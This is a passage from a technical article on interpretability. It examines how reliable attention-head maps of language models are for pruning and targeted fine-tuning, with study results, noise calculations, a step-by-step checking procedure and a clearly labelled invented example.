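A more practical difficulty is that ALPS needs a finished fine-tuned model before it can begin, so full training has already been done. The second run improves the model but saves no compute. The method could save compute if the same heads can be reused for other data. The team tested this with three new datasets for the same kinds of task, and ALPS beat full training by 5.5, 2.7 and 1.9 points. Training random heads again beat full training too, this time on all three models, by 2.3, 2.1 and 1.0 points.

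ALPS also reduced forgetting somewhat. The 8B model averaged 57.9 percent on MMLU and ARC Challenge after full training, 58.8 percent with random heads, and 61.1 percent with ALPS. The paper gives 73.2 percent for the original model, but those scores match the ones Meta published, so a different test setup may account for part of the drop from the original model's score.

### Training a few numbers per head

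The more weights a method trains, the more easily it can make up for a poor choice of heads. Methods that train very few weights should therefore depend more on the map.

*LoFiT: Localized Fine-tuning on LLM Representations* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) describes a method that adjusts the outputs of selected heads and leaves the weights inside them unchanged. To select the heads, LoFiT learns a scaling factor for every number in every head's output, with a penalty that keeps most of the factors small, and ranks the heads by the size of their factors. It then discards the factors and learns one fixed vector to add to the output of each head in the top 3 to 10 percent. In Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads with 128 numbers in each head's output, these vectors contain between 4,000 and 13,000 numbers in total.

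On truthfulness and reasoning tasks, this method worked about as well as LoRA while training 20 to 200 times fewer parameters. Heads selected for the task also did better than heads selected for a different task. This comparison is stricter than one with random heads, because generally useful heads should appear on both lists, so it's good evidence that the choice of heads can be specific to a task. But the ranking comes from a short round of training on that task, as in ALPS, and doesn't require knowing what any head does.

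*Focusing on Language* (AAAI 2026) scores heads by their importance for each language, using one forward and one backward pass. It finds that some heads matter mainly for one language and others matter for many. It then learns a soft mask with only 20 trainable numbers, which strengthens or weakens the outputs of the language heads. This improved accuracy on XQuAD, a test of reading comprehension in several languages. A model can hardly learn anything new from training 20 numbers, so the gain must come from making better use of what these heads already do. The most similar method is SEAL, which improved retrieval from long texts by learning a strength for each head.

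Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use a map to distribute LoRA's capacity across layers. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, they describe a model as a circuit, a network whose nodes are heads and MLPs and whose edges are the connections between them. When they fine-tuned models on mathematical tasks, the important nodes mostly stayed the same while the edges changed a lot, so they gave a higher LoRA rank to the layers whose edges changed most. Their method beat ordinary LoRA of similar size by an average of 2.46 percent.

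That result is evidence against using a list of heads alone, since a list contains only nodes. If fine-tuning mainly rewires connections between heads that were already important, the list may identify the right heads but not which of their weights need to change. The method also assigns ranks to whole layers, so its results are weak evidence for choosing individual heads.

### Does finding a function tell us where to change it?

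Targeted fine-tuning is based on the idea that the best place to change a function is where the model performs it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested a similar assumption about facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) and found that it did not hold.

They used causal tracing, a method for locating facts. The model reads a prompt such as "The capital of Peru is", but with noise added to the vectors for "Peru", so that it no longer gives the right answer. The experimenter then restores the clean internal vector at one layer $\ell$ and measures how much of the answer comes back:

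$$\text{effect}(\ell) = p(\text{Lima} \mid \text{noise, layer } \ell \text{ restored}) - p(\text{Lima} \mid \text{noise})$$

A large effect at layer 6 may suggest that the fact is stored near that layer and that an editor should change the MLP weights there.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues made such edits in different layers, replacing a stored fact with a new one, and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect at that layer. Tracing gave no useful guidance on which layer to edit. They could change a fact by editing weights far from where tracing had located it. When they tried other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, tracing was related to success for only one of them. Even then, the layer they edited predicted success much better than the tracing effect did.

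This is less puzzling because all layers add to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what another contributes. Tracing shows where information passes through the unedited model, while an edit only needs to be somewhere its new signal can reach the answer.

The head results are a partial answer. Training the top-ranked heads reduced sycophancy more than training random heads did on average, and LoFiT's task-specific heads beat those chosen for another task. Neither result would be expected if location were irrelevant. Location might also matter more for heads than for facts. Edits to MLPs in many layers can produce the same answer, but if only a few heads carry an operand to the equals sign, training other heads to carry it may be harder.

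But most of these experiments don't test the assumption that Hase, Bansal and colleagues questioned. ALPS and LoFiT rank heads by how they respond to training, and the circuit-based version of LoRA relies on what fine-tuning changed. Such rankings could predict where training works well even if they were unrelated to where the ability is located. Pinpoint Tuning is the better test because it ranks heads by their effect before any training. Fine-tuning random heads instead produced five sixths of the gain, which is close to what Hase, Bansal and colleagues' findings would lead us to expect.

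Random heads don't always do so well. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) trains a student model to learn from a teacher using signals for selected heads at selected positions in the text. Training on random heads at random positions did not improve SmolLM3-3B. On Qwen3-4B it matched the paper's method, with a score of 0.86, but that model had already scored 0.79 without training. Random heads may therefore look good mainly when the model needs only a small change, as when a chat model is trained to stop apologising.

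Arithmetic would be a better test case than sycophancy. Bair and colleagues found heads in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal halves the score on word problems, and two of them have a known role in copying the operands. One could separately train those heads, an equal number of random heads from the same layers, and the heads that ALPS selects for mathematics, tuning the learning rate for each set, and compare the results. Training the operand heads might well help less than training the other sets. They already copy numbers correctly most of the time, and if the model's remaining mistakes come from the MLPs that do the calculation, training the heads can't do much to correct them.

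## How far can a head map be trusted, and how can it be checked?

The first one or two heads on a list made by ablation are usually reliable, but the rest of the list often depends on how the researchers searched. Even a correct map describes only one version of a model, on one kind of prompt and under one kind of ablation. Anyone who wants to delete or retrain heads based on a map should first retest the choice on new data.

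### How much of a ranking is noise?

Bair and colleagues measured how well their faster compressed-sensing search agrees with one-pass ablation on the mathematics heads of Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the share of top heads from one-pass ablation that their search also ranked at the top, averaged over three searches.

| Test runs in the search | Top 2 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
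| 200 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 300 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

An overlap of a third between two lists of five is only 1.7 heads, though two random lists of five would almost never share any. With 300 test runs, the two methods share 2.7 heads in the top five and still only 2.7 in the top ten, so they agree on two or three heads and pick the others almost independently. Bair and colleagues explain that removing L15H13 and L16H21 causes most of the damage, while the remaining heads matter too little for either search to rank them reliably. The total damage also varies between searches by the same method. Two such searches, each with 100 test runs, found sets of five heads whose removal lowered the GSM8K score by 34.1 and 48.4 points.

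Other capabilities show the same pattern. Bair and colleagues published lists of five heads from each of four searches: greedy, one-pass and two versions of compressed sensing. Four such lists can name from 5 different heads, if they are identical, to 20, if they share none.

| Capability | Heads on all four lists | Different heads named |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems | L15H13, L16H21 | 11 |
| Short programs | L24H31 | 16 |
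| Swearing | L11H2 | 17 |
| Rhyming | L0H29 | 16 |
| Hazardous biology | none | 17 |

L11H2 is the only head that appears on more than one of the swearing lists. Three of the biology lists include L31H14, but so do three of the four cybersecurity lists and two of the three for plain sums. L31H14 is in the last layer, and all these tests seem to compare the probabilities of given answers, so the head may have more to do with that format than with any subject.

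Published lists can also contain simple mistakes. The three hazardous-knowledge lists for Llama-3.2-3B include L29H2 and L31H14, although that model has only 28 layers. They are identical to the lists for Llama-3.1-8B, so somebody probably copied them into the wrong table.

### Why a useless head can look important

Suppose that switching off a head changes 10 of a model's 100 answers, and that each change is as likely to turn a wrong answer right as a right answer wrong. The head has no real effect on the skill. The net change is then a sum of ten random steps of $+1$ or $-1$, with a standard deviation of

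$$\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2 \text{ answers, or } 3.2 \text{ percentage points.}$$

That error is modest for one head, but a search tests 1,024 heads and picks those with the worst results. The probability that all ten changes go the wrong way is $(1/2)^{10} = 1/1{,}024$, so even if no head mattered, we would expect one to show a 10-point loss. Another ten would show an 8-point loss, because there are ten ways for exactly nine of the ten changes to go wrong. The five "most important" heads would all show losses of at least 8 points, but on 100 new questions their average loss would be about zero.

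If removing a useless head changes a share $f$ of the answers to $n$ questions, the standard deviation in percentage points is

$$100\sqrt{f/n}$$

and the worst of 1,024 heads typically lies about 3.2 standard deviations below zero. With $f = 0.1$, this gives:

| Questions | Answers changed | Standard deviation | Apparent cost of the worst useless head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 points | 10 points |
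| 500 | 50 | 1.4 points | 4.6 points |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.7 points | 2.3 points |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.3 points | 1.0 points |

The 10 percent is an assumption. An experimenter can replace it with a measured figure by turning off a few random heads and counting how many answers change.

In Bair and colleagues' results, removing the top-ranked mathematics head from Llama-3.1-8B lowers the score by 28.1 points, far more than chance could produce. Removing the top-ranked programming head lowers the score by 1.4 points on a test of 500 problems. That is one standard deviation, so the head's top ranking could easily be luck.

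Learned gates are also unstable in another way, because different sets of heads can do the same job. Across all the tasks and models Nam and colleagues tested, 84 percent of heads counted as helping or interfering in at least one of ten fits. But the overall distribution of scores hardly differed between models, with an average correlation of 0.99. A map made this way can therefore correctly show how many heads a task needs without reliably identifying them.

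### Heads that predict a behaviour without controlling it

More data won't help if the search measures the wrong thing. Inference-time intervention (ITI) trains a small probe on each head, selects the heads with the most accurate probes, and adds a vector to those heads' outputs to push the model towards a behaviour, a technique called steering. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested ITI and several other steering methods on five simple instructions, such as answering in lowercase or ending with "Hope this helps!"

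The probes had to distinguish questions that came with the instruction from the same questions without it. In Qwen3-8B, this was so easy that probes on 643 to 745 of the 1,152 heads, depending on the instruction, classified all 40 validation examples correctly. ITI had to pick 48 of these tied heads, so the choice depended on how the software broke ties.

For the fixed ending, 650 heads had perfect probes, but steering the selected heads never made the model write the sentence. This result alone doesn't prove that the heads were a bad choice, because every method that changed the model's internal vectors also scored zero on that instruction. The average over all five instructions is better evidence:

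| Method, Qwen3-8B | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| No steering | 3.2% |
| Steering the 48 selected heads | 3.2% |
| Steering the whole residual stream (four methods) | 38.0 to 39.3% |
| Writing the instruction in the prompt | 95.6% |

Steering could therefore make the model follow some of these instructions, but not when applied to the heads that ITI chose. Cai and colleagues suspect that the probes relied on superficial differences, such as the wording of the extra sentence, which many heads could encode without helping to carry out the instruction. If ten of the 650 heads controlled the ending, a random selection of 48 would contain fewer than one of them on average ($48 \times 10/650 \approx 0.7$).

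Probes can still help find heads. ITI raised the share of correct tool-use decisions from 38.7 to 44.8 percent in Gemma-2-9B, and *Cognitive Mirrors* reports that strengthening the heads its probe found improved reasoning. A probe can provide candidates, but if half the model's heads get a perfect score, the classification was probably too easy.

### Zero ablation and mean ablation can rank heads differently

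A head's output on a given prompt is $\mu + \delta$, where $\mu$ is the head's average output across prompts and $\delta$ is the difference from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta$.

Suppose a model has to complete sums. Head X adds 2.0 to the scores of all number tokens whenever the prompt is a sum, and head Y adds 1.5 to the score of the right number. These invented figures show how much the right answer's score falls:

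| Ablation | Without X | Without Y |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Average over sums | 0 | about 1.5 |
| Average over ordinary text | nearly 2.0 | about 1.5 |

Zero ablation ranks head X first, while mean ablation over sums ranks head Y first. Both rankings are valid because X matters for answering with a number at all and Y matters for getting that number right.

Some measurements on Gemma 4 31B suggest this happens in practice. In the preprint *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) froze six of the model's layers and trained a thin interface around them to handle patterns of bits. He then switched off heads either by zero ablation or by replacing a head's output with its output on a different input. The replacement keeps what is common to all inputs but supplies the wrong input-specific information.

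| Task | Head | Accuracy lost with zeros | Accuracy lost with output from another input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying bits | L27H28 | 24 points | 0 |
| Copying bits | L26H28 | 22 points | 0 |
| Adding binary numbers | L27H28 | 22 points | 1 point |
| Recalling a paired item | L27H2 | 10 points | 38 points |

The first three results would make sense if later layers needed a constant part of these heads' outputs but not the information specific to each input. L27H2 seems to carry information that the recall task does need, so the wrong information hurts performance more than none. This is an interpretation, and the tasks differ too much to compare their rows closely. Still, someone who used only one kind of ablation would reach very different conclusions about which heads matter.

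Bair and colleagues compared zero ablation with mean ablation only for five heads removed together, so the similar results don't show how the two methods rank single heads. If a head matters only under zero ablation, pruning could replace it with its average output, a fixed vector that takes almost no memory.

### The same model on a different prompt

Wu and colleagues found that retrieval heads mostly attend to the first token when a model invents an answer, so these heads could look inactive in a test that uses prompts where this happens.

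The chat template can change which heads matter. Qwen3-8B can either write out its reasoning first or answer directly, depending on a few tokens in the template. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) traced the heads involved in each mode. The direct mode used all the heads that the reasoning mode used, plus many more. A map made in reasoning mode would therefore leave out many heads that the model uses when it answers directly.

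Switching off five to ten of the extra heads raised the direct mode's score on AIME 2024 from 30.0 to 36.6 percent and on GPQA from 44.9 to 49.4, but lowered it on AMC, an easier mathematics competition, from 67.4 to 61.4. With up to 64 attempts per AIME problem, the intact model solved slightly more problems than the one with heads switched off. Park and colleagues suggest that the extra heads help the model try different approaches. If so, a test with one attempt per question could make these heads look harmful.

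A head that matters on only a few prompts is easy to overlook. If removing it lowers the score by 50 points on 2 percent of prompts and has no effect on the others, the average drops by 1 point, well below the noise in a test of 100 questions. The prompts for the search should therefore come from the intended use and include its rare cases, and the experimenter should check the results for each type of prompt separately.

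One can also measure how sensitive a map is to its examples. Wang, Hu and colleagues, who developed the circuit-based version of LoRA, did this for connections between parts of a model. They changed 10 to 90 percent of the examples, for instance by turning additions into subtractions, traced the connections again, and calculated the overlap:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of connections. The same formula works for heads: two lists of five heads with two in common contain eight distinct heads, so $J = 2/8 = 0.25$. The connections in trained models were more stable than those in a randomly initialised one. But stability doesn't prove that a label is right, because a probe that uses a superficial cue will pick up the same cue every time.

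### Training makes a map out of date

Park and colleagues compared models before and after training on long reasoning. They traced a circuit in each version and called a head emergent if it appeared only after training. Two kinds of training produced quite different patterns in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B:

- Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions added many heads, mostly in the middle and later layers. About half of them had appeared by step 100, and most stayed to the end.
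- GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards correct answers, added heads and dropped them again as the reward rose and fell. The final set was small and overlapped little with the heads from supervised fine-tuning.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the new heads were in the early and middle layers instead, so one can't predict from another model where they will appear. Models distilled from a stronger model's output also gained heads. They kept about two thirds of the original circuit's heads, so the old map would have been wrong about the other third.

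These results are good evidence that circuits change, but weaker evidence that the new heads do the reasoning. To trace the circuits, Park and colleagues contrasted the typical openings of the two models' answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" and "To determine the". Some of the new heads may therefore produce only a different style of opening. The ablation results are also hard to interpret. The table shows accuracy in percent for two of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models.

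| Heads switched off | AIME 2024, 1.5B | AMC, 1.5B | AIME 2024, 7B | AMC, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| emergent "reasoning" heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| heads only in the original circuit | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| heads from a trivia circuit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

In the smaller model, switching off the emergent heads lowered the AIME score by one problem out of 30, and it lowered the AMC score less than switching off the supposedly outdated heads did. The trivia heads probably include a universal head, since the model failed at everything without them. In the larger model, all three interventions raised the AIME score, so the intact model's score may have been low by chance. Results from switching off random heads would have made these numbers easier to judge.

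In another experiment, Park and colleagues changed the strength of heads that had emerged during GRPO. Strengthening them by 30 percent in the original model raised its score on the MATH test from 56 to 60, but halving their strength raised it to 63. If both changes help, we can't learn much from the score about what the heads do.

Nam and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The share of heads that helped with mathematics in all ten fits fell from 24.6 to 18.3 percent, while the share that interfered in at least one fit rose from 13.8 to 47.2 percent. A map of the base model is therefore a poor guide to the instruction-tuned version, even though both have the same number of heads in the same positions.

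A task can come to depend on different heads even when the heads don't change. In one of Bektursun's trained versions, zeroing L27H2 alone raised the error on the recall task by 10 points. In another test, zeroing four heads including L27H2 raised it only from 5 to 7 percent. He takes this as a sign that newly trained interfaces solve the task with other heads, although the layers that contain the heads stayed frozen. The evidence is indirect because the preprint doesn't identify the replacement heads.

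Maps may go out of date more slowly towards the end of training. When Wang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on arithmetic and related tasks, fewer heads, MLPs and connections changed between successive checkpoints as accuracy levelled off. Someone who plans to prune after fine-tuning should make the map from the final checkpoint and, if possible, compare it with a map from a slightly earlier one.

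### What changes in mixture-of-experts models?

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router selects which of a layer's MLPs, called experts, process each token. Most of the evidence about head maps comes from models without a router, but the design itself suggests two complications.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router chooses experts based on the residual stream, so removing a head can send a token to a different expert. Suppose two experts have router scores of 2.10 and 2.00, and only the higher-scoring one gets the token. Removing a head that contributes 0.05 to this difference leaves the choice unchanged, but removing one that contributes 0.15 sends the token to the other expert, whose output may be completely different. Removing either of two similar heads can therefore cause very different amounts of damage.

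Second, a head may matter only for tokens that reach a particular expert. If that expert handles one token in 64, an average over all tokens will make the head look nearly useless.

An experimenter can separate these effects by running the ablated model twice, once normally and once with every token forced to the experts that the intact model chose. The difference between the two scores is the damage from changed routing. Subjects or languages that use different experts are also worth checking separately.

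### A procedure for checking a proposed removal or fine-tuning

The following steps assume that somebody already has a map and a list of heads to remove or train.

1. Write down the exact model version, prompt template and type of ablation, and decide how much loss would be acceptable. Check that every head on the list exists in the model, and note which heads share keys and values.

2. Test the heads on questions that played no part in the search. Two thousand questions reduce the noise to about 0.7 points under the assumption above. If $b$ answers go from right to wrong and $c$ go from wrong to right, calculate
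$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$
For a head chosen in advance, a value above 2 is fairly convincing. For the worst of 1,024 heads, it takes about 3.9 to keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5 percent. A search with 100 questions and ten changed answers can't reach that, since its highest possible value is $10/\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$.

3. Compare the list with random heads from the same layers, using at least ten random draws. When Bair and colleagues removed five random heads, the loss on GSM8K had a standard deviation of 5.8 points, so a single draw can easily mislead. With ten draws, the uncertainty in the average falls to about 1.8 points.

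4. Match the size of the heads' output matrices too, if possible. Bektursun trained a simulated robot arm to move cubes using one frozen layer of Gemma. Zeroing L26H28 lowered its success rate by 53 points, and zeroing a control head in the same layer lowered it by 17, a ratio of 3.2. With a control whose output matrix was of similar size, the ratio was only 1.2. The first control was also unusually harmless, since the average head in that layer cost 26 points. Over five training runs, the ratio to the first control averaged 1.8.

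5. Switch off all the listed heads together, as well as one at a time, in case some of them back each other up. If the joint loss is much larger than the sum of the single losses, switch off smaller groups to find the heads responsible.

6. Use a second dataset for the same capability, preferably in a different format. If the label is "arithmetic", the damage should appear in both word problems and plain sums, and in both written answers and multiple choice.

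7. Test unrelated abilities, and include long written answers, recall of facts, long documents and the languages that users will write in. Look at each score separately, not just the average. For a model that the public will use, include a test of whether it still refuses harmful requests.

8. For fine-tuning, also train the same number of random heads, all heads, and a LoRA adapter. Tune the learning rate for each and repeat the training from several random starts.

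9. Make a new map after any training, and repeat the joint ablation before using it to remove more heads.

The joint test on one dataset takes less computing than the search. The test needs 2,000 answers each for the intact model, the chosen heads and ten random sets, which is $12 \times 2{,}000 = 24{,}000$ answers. A one-pass search over 1,024 heads, with 100 questions per head, needs about 102,000 answers.

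### An invented example: the "programming" heads

The numbers in this example are invented. A company uses a model with eight billion weights and 1,024 heads to answer questions about contracts. It never needs the model to write programs, so its engineers want to delete the programming heads. They ablate each head separately and test the model on 100 programming problems and 100 multiple-choice questions about contracts. For 24 of the heads, ablation lowers the programming score by at least 8 points and the contract score by at most 2. The engineers label these heads "programming".

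By the calculation above, about eleven useless heads should pass the first condition by chance, and about nine of those should also pass the second. The engineers retest all 24 heads on 2,000 new programming problems. Removing any one of nine heads has almost no effect on the score. Removing any one of the other fifteen lowers it by 2 to 4 points, so their effect on programming is real.

The engineers then switch off all fifteen heads together and compare the effect with that of switching off random heads from the same layers. Each test has 2,000 questions, and the scores are percentages.

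| Test | All heads on | 15 labelled heads off | 15 random heads off, average of ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, as in the search | 60 | 22 | 57 |
| Programming with one-letter variable names | 62 | 59 | 59 |
| Contracts, choosing among four answers | 84 | 83 | 83 |
| Contracts, quoting the answer word for word | 78 | 41 | 75 |

The second row shows that the label is wrong, because the model can still program when variable names are short. The first and third rows alone would make the plan look like a success. The fifteen heads copy unusual strings exactly. The model needs this to reproduce long variable names in programs, as well as company names, dates and amounts in contracts.

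Switching off any one of the fifteen copying heads lowers the quotation score by less than a point, because the others can still copy the string. A program may contain dozens of names and fails if one is wrong, so losing even one copying head noticeably lowers the programming score. The search therefore found these heads when it used programming problems but not when it used contracts.

Suppose the engineers delete the heads anyway and fine-tune the model on contract questions, which brings the quotation score back to 73 percent. Other heads may now do the copying. The old map has no label for them, so a second round of pruning based on it could delete them too. Deleting all fifteen original heads also removes only about 16 million weights, or 0.2 percent of the model.
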